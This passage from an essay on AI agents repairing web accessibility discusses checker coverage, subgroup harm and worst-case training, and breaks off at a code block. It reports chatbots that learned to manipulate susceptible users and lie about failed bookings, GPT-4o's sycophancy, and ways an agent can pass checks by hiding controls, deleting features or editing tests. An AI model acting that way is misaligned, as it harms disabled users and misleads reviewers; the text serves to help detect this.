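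When the shop can measure the group separately, the difference is 5 percentage points instead of a twentieth of a point, and the formula gives a required sample of about 150 screen-reader users per arm. The formula is rough when one rate is zero, and an exact test needs closer to 160. The gain among other customers no longer hides the difference. Even if only one screen-reader user in ten agrees to take part, the test needs a twentieth of the traffic that the overall comparison would, though the volunteers may be more skilled or more patient than the rest.

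Measuring a group separately matters even more when the group is smaller. If the group makes up 0.1% of visitors, comparing overall averages would require nearly 300 million visitors per arm, while comparing results for the group alone would require about 150,000.

These assumptions make the harm easier for the shop to detect than it might be in practice. Screen-reader users may already buy less often than others because of barriers elsewhere on the site. If their purchase rate were 2.5% before the change, the overall comparison would need almost 12 million visitors per arm. If the old checkout also used a `div` as its Pay button, both arms would exclude these users equally, and a test of any size would miss the problem.

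### How badly served users disappear from the data

Over a longer period the group may shrink, because people who can't use a product stop trying. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) presented the best-known mathematical model of this feedback loop in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. They had in mind systems such as speech recognisers, which companies retrain on data from whoever still uses them. Training usually minimises the average loss, where loss measures how badly the system did on one occasion. A small group contributes little to the average, so the system can serve it badly and still score well.

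In their model, the expected number of users in group *k* changes from one round of training to the next as follows:

λₖ(*t* + 1) = λₖ(*t*) × ν(*R*ₖ) + *b*ₖ

Here λₖ is the number of users in a group, *R*ₖ is the group's average loss, ν is the fraction who stay at that level of loss, and *b*ₖ is the number of newcomers. Suppose that each of two groups gains 1,000 newcomers every round and loses a share of its users equal to its error rate. Its size then settles at 1,000 divided by its error rate, which is 10,000 users with 10% errors and 2,000 with 50% errors. Two groups of equal size in the outside world now supply 83% and 17% of the data, and the next round of training will further favour the group with more users.

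Treating both groups equally at the start doesn't necessarily prevent this. In one of the paper's examples, a system chooses a single setting for all users. Half want −1, half want +1, and each user's loss is the squared distance between the setting and what they want. A setting of 0 gives the lowest average loss, with a loss of 1 for each half. But if slightly more users from one half happen to stay, the setting moves towards what they want, and even more of them stay. Under the example's retention rule, a small surplus grows by about 10% a round, until the system gives one half exactly what it wants.

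Hashimoto and colleagues' remedy is to minimise a worst case instead of the average. The method, distributionally robust optimisation, considers every way of reweighting the users within certain limits and trains against the least favourable. The developer sets the limits by guessing the size of the smallest group that needs protection. For a group of 1%, they must be wide enough to include a weighting in which that 1% counts as the whole population. The group's own loss then can't exceed the worst case, so pushing down the worst case also limits the group's loss. In practice, the training program picks a threshold η and minimises the average of

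[max(loss − η, 0)]²

so cases with a loss below η count for nothing, and cases far above it count most.

Reweighting doesn't require knowing who belongs to which group, which seems to suit the web, where membership is private. But it does require a measure of each person's loss. A sales log records a blind customer's failed purchase the same way as the 95% of visits that end without a sale anyway, and a screenshot critic gives the page the same score whoever visits it, so reweighting can't recover the difference from either. A team that has test results for particular groups, such as screen-reader users, can simply track the lowest group score and can also include it in a reward.

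The paper tested the remedy on an autocomplete system for typing tweets. The researchers trained models on 366,361 tweets in varying mixtures of African-American English and standard American English, using either the average or the worst-case objective. They then paid 1,000 online workers to retype ten tweets each in one of the two dialects and asked the workers whether they would keep using the system. They used the answers to simulate how the user base would change. The worst-case objective raised median satisfaction for the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would stay from 0.7 to 0.85, with a slight decline for the majority.

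This is moderate evidence. Real people gave the satisfaction scores, but the experimenters assigned them a dialect to type in, and nobody actually left the service over successive rounds.

Hashimoto and colleagues warn that the high-loss cases their method finds may not correspond to any group that suffers discrimination, so they advise against using it for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions. They also note that it gives extra weight to outliers, so an attacker can create bad cases that look like a neglected minority. On a shopping site, bots and dropped connections could have the same effect.

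Their argument draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a society should arrange its institutions to benefit its worst-off members, and it is open to the same criticisms. One is that the principle is extremely risk-averse, since it can justify a large loss for most people in return for a small gain for the worst-off. That hardly matters for the Pay control, because a native button takes nothing away from sighted customers. But it can matter for accessibility work by agents, since the general accessibility instructions in Huq and colleagues' experiment came with a large loss of working features.

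### Chatbots that treated a susceptible minority differently

In other products too, a good average can hide harm to a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots to earn users' approval, as a company might with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely.

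In one setting, users talked to the chatbot as if to a therapist, often about a temptation such as drug use. The researchers made some users "gameable", meaning they would reward the chatbot for encouraging the harmful behaviour, while the others rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged the harmful behaviour only with them, while treating the other 98% properly. In the main experiment, the researchers described the gameable users as gullible or overdependent, which made them easy to spot, but they report that the result held without that description.

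Standard benchmarks did not detect the change. After training with 2% gameable users, the model's scores didn't differ from the original model's on two benchmarks for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, and one for toxic language. The benchmark questions presumably lacked the cues that set off the harmful behaviour.

Worst-case training on the ratings wouldn't have helped here, because the harmed users gave high ratings and so appeared to be among the best served. The shop has the opposite problem, because its excluded customers leave no rating.

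Two safeguards had mixed results. Adding conventional safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings but backfired in a booking task. The chatbot had learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error. With the filter, it stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking.

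The harmful behaviour also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, up to 27 billion parameters. The experiment shows that training can produce this kind of targeting, but it had no human users and doesn't show how often this happens in practice. Williams and colleagues cite a study with real people, done at about the same time by Wen and colleagues. In that study, training on human ratings led models to mislead evaluators about factual and coding questions, which supports the general mechanism but not the targeting of a minority.

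### The GPT-4o update that users liked in testing

A few months later, ratings from real users contributed to a public failure. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and received affirmations praising hunger.

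OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed its checks. Training had included a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive results from users.

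A larger A/B test of OpenAI's GPT-4o update would probably have made the launch look even safer, because OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the answers, and people can like an answer that harms them. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The shop in the earlier example does measure the right thing, completed purchases, but the affected group is too small to see.

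OpenAI's account doesn't break down the effects by type of user, so it can't show whether a vulnerable minority suffered most of the harm. The excessive agreeableness was widespread, which helped people notice it quickly. By Sunday 27 April the company had concluded that something was wrong, and it began restoring the old version the next day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. A fault that affected only 1% of them would have reached 5 million people, and most of the others would have had no reason to complain.

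OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let more volunteers try models before launch. It also committed to blocking a release based on testers' judgement, even when the A/B results look good. Under a similar rule, the shop would hold back its new checkout if a single blind tester reported being unable to pay, no matter how much the page had raised sales.

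## How much automated accessibility checkers catch

An automated checker costs little to run and needs no accessibility expert to operate it, so it is the obvious way to check the accessibility of an agent's work. Its value depends on its coverage, the share of faults it can detect. Published coverage figures mostly run from about 13% to 57%, and one test found less than 4% for the weakest tool. *Flow-A11y* (2026), a paper on accessibility testing, gives a single range of 30–57% of "real-world WCAG failures", but researchers calculated coverage in different ways. Some measured it as a share of the criteria in the standard, some as a share of the barriers they had planted on a test page, and others as a share of the individual issues in audits of real sites.

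### How one site can give both 30% and 70%

Suppose an expert audits the online shop and finds 100 issues, which together violate ten WCAG criteria. A checker then scans the same pages.

| Fault | Issues | Found by the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Pale grey text, all in one shade | 60 | 60 |
| Product photos without a text alternative | 9 | 9 |
| Page language not declared | 1 | 1 |
| Faults under seven other criteria, including the Pay control | 30 | 0 |

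The checker finds issues under three of the ten criteria, so its coverage by criteria is 30%. It finds 70 of the 100 issues, so its coverage by issues is 70%. Both figures are correct, and they differ because the shop uses one shade of grey for 60 pieces of text.

If a developer darkens that grey, 40 issues under nine criteria remain, and the checker finds ten of them. Its coverage is then 25% by issues and 22% by criteria, even though the checker itself hasn't changed. The problem with the Pay control is among the 30 issues it misses both before and after the fix.

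People seem to disagree about what such a percentage means. In an informal Twitter poll, described in *What Does X% of Issues Mean?*, Roselli asked how people understood "issues" in the claim that a tool finds X% of them. Of the 206 who answered, 42.7% chose WCAG success criteria and 38.3% chose the tool's own list of items.

### Where the 57% comes from

The highest figure is from Deque's *The Automated Accessibility Coverage Report* (2021). Deque develops axe-core and sells both testing tools and audits, so it benefits from a high figure. The company pooled more than 2,000 audits of over 13,000 pages or page states, all tested both with axe-core and manually. Axe-core found 169,242 of the 294,958 issues recorded, or 57.38%. Deque used only the first audit of each page. It counted a fault in a shared header once, however many pages used the header, but counted ten unlabelled fields as ten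 issues.

The same audits give much lower figures when coverage is counted by criterion. Axe-core found at least one issue under 16 of the 50 criteria at levels A and AA of WCAG 2.1 (32%). It found more than half of a criterion's recorded issues for only six of the 50 (12%). One set of audits can therefore produce nearly the whole range of published figures, depending on how coverage is counted.

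Deque prefers to count issues because the count reflects the repair work. Ten fields without labels break one criterion, but a developer has to fix each field. An issue count is useful for planning a budget but less useful for judging whether a customer can complete a payment, because axe-core's detection rate varied enormously between types of fault.

| Criterion | Issues in Deque's audits | Found by axe-core |
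|---|---|---|
| 1.4.3 Text contrast | 88,714 | 83% |
| 1.1.1 Text alternatives | 23,701 | 68% |
| 4.1.2 Name, role, value | 48,287 | 54% |
| 3.3.2 Labels or instructions | 2,537 | 20% |
| 2.1.1 Keyboard | 9,412 | 2% |
| 2.4.3 Focus order | 9,553 | 0% |
| 2.4.7 Focus visible | 7,312 | 0% |

Contrast alone accounts for 25 of the 57 percentage points. The last three rows cover whether everything can be operated from the keyboard, whether the Tab key moves through the page in a sensible order, and whether the user can see which element has focus. Axe-core found 234 of the 26,277 issues in those rows, less than 1%. The Pay control fails the keyboard criterion.

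Deque's *The Semi-Automated Accessibility Testing Coverage Report* (2022) puts coverage higher still, at 80.39% on the same kind of data. The extra 23 points, which an unattended scan would miss, come from having a person work through guided questions and exercises, such as trying each function with the keyboard. This raises coverage of the keyboard criterion from 2% to 47%.

### Does the figure fall to 31% without a retired criterion?

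Deque's total includes issues under criterion 4.1.1, Parsing, which required well-formed code and which WCAG 2.2 has since dropped. The criterion accounted for 34,488 issues. Axe-core found 31,137 of them, almost a fifth of all its detections.

In *WCAG 2.2 Removes 4.1.1 Parsing and How axe-core is Impacted*, a post on Deque's blog, Fiers (2023) explains that browsers handled faulty code differently until HTML 5 standardised it, and that the differences hurt people who relied on assistive technology most. Axe-core tested only one part of criterion 4.1.1, whether two elements had the same ID, and two of its three rules for this covered cases with no practical effect on accessibility. So some of the issues counted in the 57% were not barriers to anybody.

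According to Roselli's post, Steve Faulkner, a director of the consultancy TetraLogical, objected that Deque's figure drops to 31.16% without this criterion. Faulkner repeated the claim in *57/30* (2024), on the blog HTML5 Accessibility, and concluded that Deque had improved on the traditional 30% by only one point.

Deque's own table doesn't support this. Taking the retired criterion out of both the numerator and the denominator gives

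(169,242 − 31,137) / (294,958 − 34,488) = 138,105 / 260,470 = 53.0%

Removing it from the numerator alone, which would be unfair to Deque, still gives 46.8%. Faulkner doesn't show the calculation behind 31.16%, but the figure is exactly the plain average of the detection rates in the 15 rows that remain in Deque's main table, if the row for "all other criteria" counts as zero. That average gives the 2,173 issues about page language the same weight as the 88,714 about contrast, so it is closer to a count of criteria than to a count of issues, which would explain why it is near 30%. Roselli was more cautious and acknowledged that the match might be a coincidence.

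Faulkner is right that Deque changed the denominator and that the retired criterion had inflated the result. But the correction lowers the result by about four points, not 26.

The figure that matters more for a blind customer also excludes contrast issues, which don't affect screen-reader users. It is 64,372 / 171,756, or 37.5%.

### Barriers planted on test pages

Britain's Government Digital Service (2017) planted 143 accessibility barriers in 19 categories on a web page, so it knew how many there were to find. *What we found when we tested tools on the world's least-accessible webpage* reports the results for ten tools, all free or free to try. Tenon found the most barriers, 37%. If prompts for manual inspection also count, Asqatasun did best, with 41%. Google Developer Tools found the fewest, 17%. Every tool missed the same 42 barriers (29%), including links identified only by colour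 and tables with empty cells.

The team later tested more tools. *How do automated accessibility checkers compare?* (2018) reports that by April 2018 the page had 142 barriers and the 13 tools found between 13% and 40% of them, or up to 50% with prompts. Axe-core, then written aXe, found 29%, about half the share in Deque's audits. The two studies may have used different versions of it, but the difference in their designs probably matters more. On the test page, one low-contrast heading counts as much as one unreachable button, whereas an audit of a real shop finds many times more contrast faults than unreachable buttons.

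Fiers, commenting on the Government Digital Service post, objected that the page was completely unrealistic and that nobody designs tools for such pages. Another commenter, Steve Green, thought the page made the tools look too good, because most of the serious failures he met in practice involved scripted replacements for native form controls, and the page had none. Results from the page therefore can't be used to estimate how often a checker would miss the shop's Pay `div`.

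Equal Entry's *A Comparison of Automated Testing Tools for Digital Accessibility* describes an autumn 2023 test that is closer to this case. Equal Entry, which sells manual audits, built a 31-page online shop with a full purchase process. It removed the existing faults from a standard shop template and added 104 new ones, all different, with at least one under each of 47 criteria. Six well-known scanners each found between 4 and 11 of the 104 faults (3.8% to 10.6%).

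That is far below every other result, largely because of the study's design. Equal Entry chose faults that manual testers commonly find, spread them across the whole standard, and ignored anything a scanner flagged only as an alert. Evinced, which sells a competing tool, paid for the study, and the two companies agreed to leave Evinced's own tools out. Equal Entry also did not say which scanner got which score, because most of the tools' terms of use restrict published benchmarks. Still, because the faults were not repeated, the study is a useful test of what a scanner adds once a shop has fixed the faults in its template.

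The choice of faults can push the result to the other extreme. In *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair*, Wanscher, Lorensen and colleagues (2026) report that their tool for repairing pages detected all 57 violations they had planted. This confirms that the tool works as they intended, but doesn't show how many of the barriers on an ordinary page it would find.

### Counts that start from an expert's list or from the standard

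*Benchmarking Web Accessibility Evaluation Tools* (Vigo, Brown and Conway, 2013) compared six automated checkers with an expert audit of nine pages from three Australian websites. Three experts, consulting a blind specialist where necessary, agreed on a list of 650 violations under 26 criteria. Each tool had tests for 23% to 50% of the criteria and found 14% to 38% of the violations. Using the best tool for each criterion would have raised the share of violations found to 55%.

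TAW, the tool that found the most violations, was wrong in 29% of its reports. Two tools that were right at least 95% of the time found 28% and 30% of the violations. A team that uses a checker to block releases will want few false alarms, but a checker that raises few will usually miss more barriers. This trade-off didn't appear in Equal Entry's test, where the scanner that found the most planted faults raised two false alarms and the one that found the fewest raised 474.

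Groves, who has built checkers and runs a company selling accessibility services, criticized the 2013 study soon after it came out. He pointed out that three of the six tools didn't test the page as the browser renders it, and that the experts' list was, by their own account, only an estimate. The first criticism doesn't explain the checkers' poor results, since TAW was one of those three and still scored highest. The second applies to any study that treats an audit as the truth, including Deque's, because auditors also miss problems.

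The newest comparison, *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* (Mishra, Karthik and colleagues, 2026), used expert audits of 24 pages on 11 scholarly platforms. It counted each failed criterion once per page, so sixty contrast faults on one page count as one failure. The audits reported 78 such failures, and axe-core found 36% of them. The audits supported about nine in ten of the failures axe-core reported. It missed at least nine failures of the two criteria on keyboard use. The team's language-model auditors found 86% of the failures, but made many more reports that the audits didn't support.

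The 13% figure is based on judgement rather than a test. *Accessibility Scans Reliably Flag 13% of WCAG Criteria* is an article from Accessible.org, a company that promotes audits over scans. It judges that scans can flag 13% of the 55 level A and AA criteria in WCAG 2.2 with mostly accurate results, can partly detect 45% and cannot detect 42%. These percentages don't quite match the article's own table, whose rows add up to 7, 28 and 20 criteria, or 13%, 51% and 36%.

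Deque's audits offer a partial check on that judgement. In them, axe-core found none of the 4,539 issues with the contrast of buttons and icons, 11% of those with page titles and 15% of those with the purpose of form fields, though all three are among the article's seven "mostly accurate" criteria. Other scanners may do better, but a tool can have an accurate test for part of a criterion without covering the rest. *InterA11y* (2026) cites earlier counts in which WAVE covered 13 of WCAG's 86 criteria, or 15%, and a group of widely used checkers together covered one sixth.

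| Source | What counts as 100% | Share detected | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Entry, 2023 | 104 planted faults | 4–11% per tool | Sells audits; a tool vendor paid |
| *Accessibility Scans Reliably Flag 13% of WCAG Criteria* | 55 criteria | 13%, and a further 45% in part | Promotes audits |
| Vigo and colleagues, 2013 | 650 violations in expert audits | 14–38% per tool | None declared |
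| Government Digital Service, 2017 | 143 planted barriers | 17–37% per tool; 71% for ten tools together | None |
| Mishra and colleagues, 2026 | 78 failures, counted once per page and criterion | 36% | University-led research |
| Deque, 2021 | 294,958 issues in audits | 57%, or 53% without criterion 4.1.1 | Sells tools and audits |

Companies that sell or promote audits published the two lowest figures, and the company behind axe-core published the highest. Their choice of denominator was enough to produce these figures without falsifying anything. Researchers with no product to sell mostly put the share that a single tool catches between a sixth and two fifths. I am wary of reading a trend into the dates, because the tools, pages and units all changed between studies.

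### Problems that the standard doesn't cover

A checker that detected every WCAG violation would still miss barriers that WCAG doesn't describe. In *Guidelines are Only Half of the Story*, Power, Freire and colleagues (2012) watched 32 blind people think aloud as they carried out tasks on 16 websites, with ten people on each site. The participants met 1,383 problems, and the researchers judged that WCAG 2.0 criteria clearly addressed 50.4% of them.

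The largest groups of problems that the standard didn't cover involved content in the wrong place. In 187 cases, people followed a sensible link and didn't find what they expected, or found it somewhere they wouldn't have thought to look. For example, visitors to a museum's website reached the page about an object but couldn't learn which room it was in. The standard also didn't cover slow pages or broken links.

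Meeting a criterion didn't always solve the problem either. Of all the problems, 8.4% arose on pages that had implemented the relevant criterion. Participants complained 117 times that they couldn't tell where a link led, and in 41 of those cases the page satisfied the criterion on link purpose.

A missing room number also annoys sighted visitors, so it could be called a usability problem rather than an accessibility problem. Power and colleagues respond by citing earlier research in which blind people rated such shared problems as more severe than sighted people did. If the customer leaves without buying, the label hardly matters to somebody deciding whether to accept an agent's work.

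The study also bears on the choice of denominator. Sites that broke more criteria caused more problems per user (a moderate correlation of 0.54), but the number of individual violations did not correlate significantly with users' problems. This agrees with Huq and colleagues' small test, in which blind people had the most trouble on a site that ranked in the middle by number of elements in violation. Counting issues may be a poor guide to a blind person's experience, even if it is a good guide to a developer's workload.

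The study's participants used screen readers from 2011 or earlier, and WCAG has gained criteria since then. Only four of the 16 sites conformed to any level of WCAG 2.0, so the study is weak evidence on whether conformance helps. The figure of one half may not hold elsewhere. Multiplying it by the 37.5% from Deque's audits gives a very rough guess that a checker finds about a fifth of the problems a blind person meets, but the two studies counted different things on different sites.

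### What happens to coverage when an agent fixes everything the checker reports

Most of these studies measured coverage on pages that nobody had adjusted to pass the checker. Deque used the first audit of each page, though some of its customers may already have used a free scanner. The Government Digital Service and Equal Entry left their planted faults in place until the tools had run. An agent with access to the checker can instead scan the page, fix whatever the checker reports, and scan again until the report is empty.

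Suppose a page has 100 barriers, Deque's 57% figure is correct, and each repair removes one reported barrier and affects nothing else.

| Barriers fixed | Barriers left | Reported by the checker | Coverage of the barriers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 57 | 57% |
| 30 | 70 | 27 | 39% |
| 50 | 50 | 7 | 14% |
| 57 | 43 | 0 | 0% |

In general, if a page starts with *N* barriers, the checker can detect *D* of them and the agent has fixed *x* of those *D*, then coverage of what remains is

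(*D* − *x*) / (*N* − *x*)

which reaches zero when *x* = *D*. The rules are the same in every row of the table. The agent has used up everything that they can detect.

A checker with 90% coverage would leave ten barriers instead of 43, which is a large gain for users, but it would still detect none of those ten.

A checker's published coverage is not a reliable guide to how many barriers it missed on a particular page. A commenter on Roselli's post warned against using it this way, noting that a tool might find anything from none to all of a page's issues. If a checker that finds 57% of barriers reports 57, the estimate is that it missed about 43. If it reports none, the same calculation gives 0 × 43/57 = 0 missed barriers, even though the page may have barriers that the tool failed to find.

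A perfect score shows that the 57 detectable barriers are gone, which may help people with low vision a great deal, but it doesn't measure the other 43. A second shop might have started with the same 57 detectable barriers and only three others. After the agents finish, both shops have a perfect score, but the first has about 14 times as many barriers left as the second.

A clean scan can be better evidence than this when nobody has tuned the page to pass, because it suggests that the developers were careful. A team that labels its fields and gives its images text alternatives without prompting has probably thought about keyboard access too. Once a page has been tuned to the scan, it can pass without that care. HTTP Archive, which scans millions of sites for its yearly *Web Almanac*, gives a similar warning, citing Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once it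 becomes a target.

The assumption that repairs affect nothing else is a simplification. An agent that replaces a `div` with a native button to satisfy a rule about roles also fixes keyboard access, but one that only adds `role="button"` does not. Repairs can also create barriers, as some did in Huq and colleagues' experiment. The figure of 43 can therefore rise or fall while the score stays perfect.

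*Comparing Manual and Free Automated WCAG Reviews* (Roselli, 2023) shows how much automated checkers can miss. Roselli reviewed the home page of a fairly popular site by hand, using three screen readers, and found 37 distinct failures under 18 WCAG criteria. On the same page, IBM's checker reported five failures, the most of any checker, while ARC reported three, Axe two and WAVE none.

No tool reported either failure that Roselli rated critical. At 200% zoom, one item in the navigation menu lay off the screen and the user couldn't scroll to it. In a narrow window, the keyboard focus could move behind the open menu, where the user couldn't see it. The tools also missed three fields whose only visible label was a placeholder, the same fault as on the shop's checkout page.

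Axe found two of the 37 faults, or about 5%, compared with 57% for the same engine in Deque's audits. Roselli doesn't report whether the site's developers had used a checker, so the page doesn't prove that tuning to one caused the difference. The result also comes from a single page and a single reviewer, who sells such reviews and had nobody check the findings. Still, the page resembles the bottom rows of the table, with few faults left that a checker can detect and many that it can't.

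Vigo and colleagues found a milder version of the pattern across three sites. The tools did better on the less accessible sites, which had more of the common, stereotyped faults, and worse on the subtler faults of the more accessible sites.

*Systems for Scaling Accessibility Efforts in Large Computing Courses* (2025) describes how university staff used axe-core to find and resolve over 1,000 issues on more than 300 pages, with no false positives. The staff also list things that such tests can't determine, including whether a text alternative is correct, whether the reading order makes sense, and whether text is legible over a background image.

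A page with a perfect score can lose it when a checker adds new rules. In Deque's 2021 data, axe-core found only 6% of the cases in which a control's accessible name didn't match its visible label. Version 4.14.0, which Fiers announced in October 2026, returns a result for any control whose name doesn't contain its visible label. A page that an agent had tuned to an older version may now fail. Once the agent has access to the new version, it can clear those faults too, and the checker will then find none of the faults that remain.

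## Ways a page can pass a check and still block its users

An agent can also clear the errors from a checker's report without fixing anything. In *Building the most inaccessible site possible with a perfect Lighthouse score* (2019), the web developer Manuel Matuzović deliberately built a page that shut out people using a keyboard, a mouse or a screen reader. Lighthouse, Google's page-auditing tool, still gave it 100 out of 100 for accessibility, a score based on a selection of axe-core's rules. He meant the page as a warning about relying on the score. It proves that such a result is possible, but it doesn't show whether AI agents produce anything like it, and the evidence on that varies a good deal from one pattern to the next.

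### Text alternatives that don't describe the picture

Suppose the shop sells a kettle in six colours, and only the photos show which is which. An agent clears six missing text alternatives by writing this for each photo:

```html
<img src="kettle-3.jpg" alt="product image">
```

The simplest rule for images checks only that an `alt` attribute exists. The checker in *WebAccessVL* (2026), a paper on repairing pages with a vision-language model, works this way. Some checkers also examine the text. *Human or LLM?* (Suh and Malek, 2025) lists a rule in the checker QualWeb for text alternatives "that are not alternatives", such as a filename. That rule may catch "product image", but it is unlikely to catch "A kettle on a white background", which is true of all six photos. An empty alternative, `alt=""`, also passes many checks, because it is the correct way to make a screen reader skip a decorative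 picture.

If a page uses the same text description for pictures of six kettles in different colours, a blind customer hears the same phrase six times and has to guess the colour. A reviewer can expose this fault by giving somebody the page's text without its pictures and asking them to order the red kettle.

An image's text alternative can clearly pass a check and still be meaningless, but none of the studies in this section documents this in AI output. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A11YRepair* that rule-based checkers struggle to judge whether a text alternative matches its picture. When they reviewed their own system's repairs by hand, they found new faults that the checker had missed, but none was a meaningless alternative.

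### When the spoken name contradicts the visible label

The customer's basket holds five items, each with a button marked Remove. A blind customer pressing Tab hears "Remove, button" five times and has to work out which item each button belongs to. An agent tries to help:

```html
<button aria-label="Delete red kettle from basket">Remove</button>
```

The `aria-label` attribute replaces the button's text as its accessible name, so the blind customer now hears which item the button deletes. But a customer who uses voice control sees the word Remove and says "click Remove", and the software finds no control with that name. Voice-control programs can usually number every control, so this customer may still be able to click the button by saying its number, once they realise that saying the visible label doesn't work.

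The repair has moved the harm from one unseen group to another. A team that tested only with blind customers would correctly rate the new version higher for those customers, but would miss the harm to the other group.

The agent caused the problem by replacing the button's visible words when it could have added to them. With `aria-label="Remove red kettle"`, the blind customer hears which item the button affects, and the voice command works again. If the extra information is long, the developer can leave the name alone and use `aria-describedby` to attach a description, which screen readers announce after the name.

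WCAG criterion 2.5.3, Label in Name, requires a control's accessible name to contain the text that the control displays. IBM's checker and recent versions of axe-core have a rule that compares the two. If a button displays "Remove", the rule flags the accessible name "Delete red kettle from basket" and passes "Remove red kettle". An older or narrower checker may pass both because it only checks that the button has a name. A tester can find the mismatch by speaking each visible label to a voice-control program and seeing whether the right control responds.

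Of these patterns, mismatches between a control's visible label and its accessible name have the best evidence in AI output. Huq and colleagues, whose agents often produced them, describe a course catalogue with a button whose visible words were "EpochHistory, in context" and whose accessible name was "Go to course catalog." The name tells a screen-reader user where the button leads, which the visible words don't, but a voice-control user looking at the page wouldn't think to say it. Suh and Malek found more mismatches in code by the model Qwen2.5-Coder than in the human-written originals, though GPT-4o handled labels well.

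Huang and colleagues traced how a model's repairs to one page came to conflict. The page had three icons without names, which the model repaired one at a time. It added titles inside the drawings of two icons, then added an `aria-label` for the third at the place where the page inserts an icon. This last edit clashed with the earlier ones and left two controls whose names didn't match their visible text. Violations fell from three to two, so a rule that accepts any fall in the total would have accepted the result.

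Repairing violations one at a time can create new ones. In a trial on 250 violations from five projects, the best of three existing repair systems reduced violations by 73% when it handled each one separately, but it created 41 new ones. When it received the whole report at once, it reduced violations by only 32% but created five new ones.

### Hiding a control instead of repairing it

Suppose a checker reports that the shop's payment button, which shows only a picture of a bank card, has no accessible name. The agent could give it one. It could also write this:

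```html
<div aria-hidden="true">
  <button tabindex="-1" onclick="pay()"><svg>...</svg></button>
</div>
```

Rules about names generally apply only to elements in the accessibility tree. Adding `aria-hidden` to an unnamed button removes it from that tree, so the report no longer lists the missing name. Another rule forbids hiding anything the Tab key can reach, but `tabindex="-1"` removes the button from the Tab order. Deque University gives a button hidden this way as an example that passes.

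The rule is meant to stop keyboard focus from landing on something the screen reader ignores, and it does that properly. Deque University adds that anyone who hides visible content from assistive technology must provide an equivalent, but the rule doesn't test for one.

This page is worse for a blind customer than the original checkout, where the screen reader at least read out "Pay £42.00" and a simulated click might have worked. On this page, the customer hears nothing. Sighted customers who use only the keyboard can't check out either.

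A reviewer can list everything on the page that responds to a mouse click and look for each item in the accessibility tree. Comparing the tree before and after the repair also helps, because decorative icons can reasonably disappear from it but a payment button shouldn't.

In *LLM Based Web Accessibility Repair* (Oyelayo, Abushaqra and colleagues, 2026), the model Kimi K2.5 repaired saved web pages, and in some of them it applied `aria-hidden` to containers whose controls could still receive focus. Axe-core flags this. None of these studies shows a model then adding `tabindex="-1"`, the single attribute that would clear the new finding.

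### A role without its keyboard behaviour

The imitation Pay button described earlier, with `role="button"` but no response to Enter or Space, is the simplest case of this pattern. More complicated controls promise more. Here is a choice of delivery speeds:

```html
<div role="radiogroup" aria-label="Delivery">
  <div role="radio" aria-checked="true" tabindex="0"
       onclick="pick(0)">Standard</div>
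  <div role="radio" aria-checked="false" tabindex="-1"
       onclick="pick(1)">Express</div>
</div>
```

In a group of radio buttons, Tab moves to the selected option and the arrow keys move between options, so it is correct to leave the unselected Express option out of the Tab order. But this page lacks the script needed to handle the arrow keys, so users can't reach Express with Tab or the arrow keys. A checker that looks at the markup still finds valid roles, names and states.

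The screen reader announces something like "Standard, radio button, checked". The customer presses the down arrow, the usual way to move between radio buttons, and nothing happens. They may still be able to select Express with a click simulated by the screen reader, but a sighted customer who uses only the keyboard can't select it.

A script can test keyboard control by focusing on the Standard option, sending a down arrow and checking whether `aria-checked` has become true for Express. W3C publishes the expected keys for common kinds of control, so a team can write such tests once for each kind.

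There is little evidence that AI produces this pattern. Silktide, which sells accessibility software, published a sample that it says came from an AI coding assistant asked for an accessible button. The sample is a `div` with a button role and a click handler but no keyboard support. Silktide does not name the assistant or give the full prompt. Oyelayo and colleagues found that Kimi K2.5 gave the radio role to buttons that belonged to no group, a related fault that a rule can detect. Their procedure also removed scripts from each page before giving it to the model, so the model had no information about which keys worked.

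### Removing the feature

The shop lets customers pick a delivery date from a calendar that works only with a mouse. Making the calendar work by keyboard would take some effort. An agent could replace it with one line:

```html
<input type="hidden" name="delivery" value="earliest">
```

Removing a form's calendar eliminates every violation inside it, and the form still submits. But nobody can choose a date anymore, including the disabled customers the repair was for. This is easier to notice than the other patterns because sighted customers lose the feature too. A functional test will catch it if the test picks a date, but not if it accepts the default date and goes straight to payment. A reviewer should therefore run the original tests on the new page and also compare the controls, images and text before and after the repair.

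Common measures of repair can't distinguish deletion from repair. Huang and colleagues calculate their solve rate as

(*V*before − *V*after) / *V*before

where *V* is the number of violations the checker finds. Deleting a faulty element raises this rate just as much as fixing it. Their system has some protection, since it rejects a patch if the page no longer renders correctly or produces new script errors, and the researchers also checked a set of final results for lost functionality. Wanscher and colleagues built a loop that accepts a change only if the number of violations falls. It rejected all 126 deliberately harmful changes they tried. But a loop that looked only at the count would accept a style rule that hid a faint caption, because hidden text has no contrast to measure.

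It is still unclear whether agents delete features to satisfy a checker. Huq and colleagues' agents lost working features when given accessibility instructions, and about 30% of Kimi K2.5's repairs changed the page's structure. But neither study counted how often a model removed something deliberately or by accident.

### Narrowing the test

An agent with access to the project's files can leave the page alone and edit the test:

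```js
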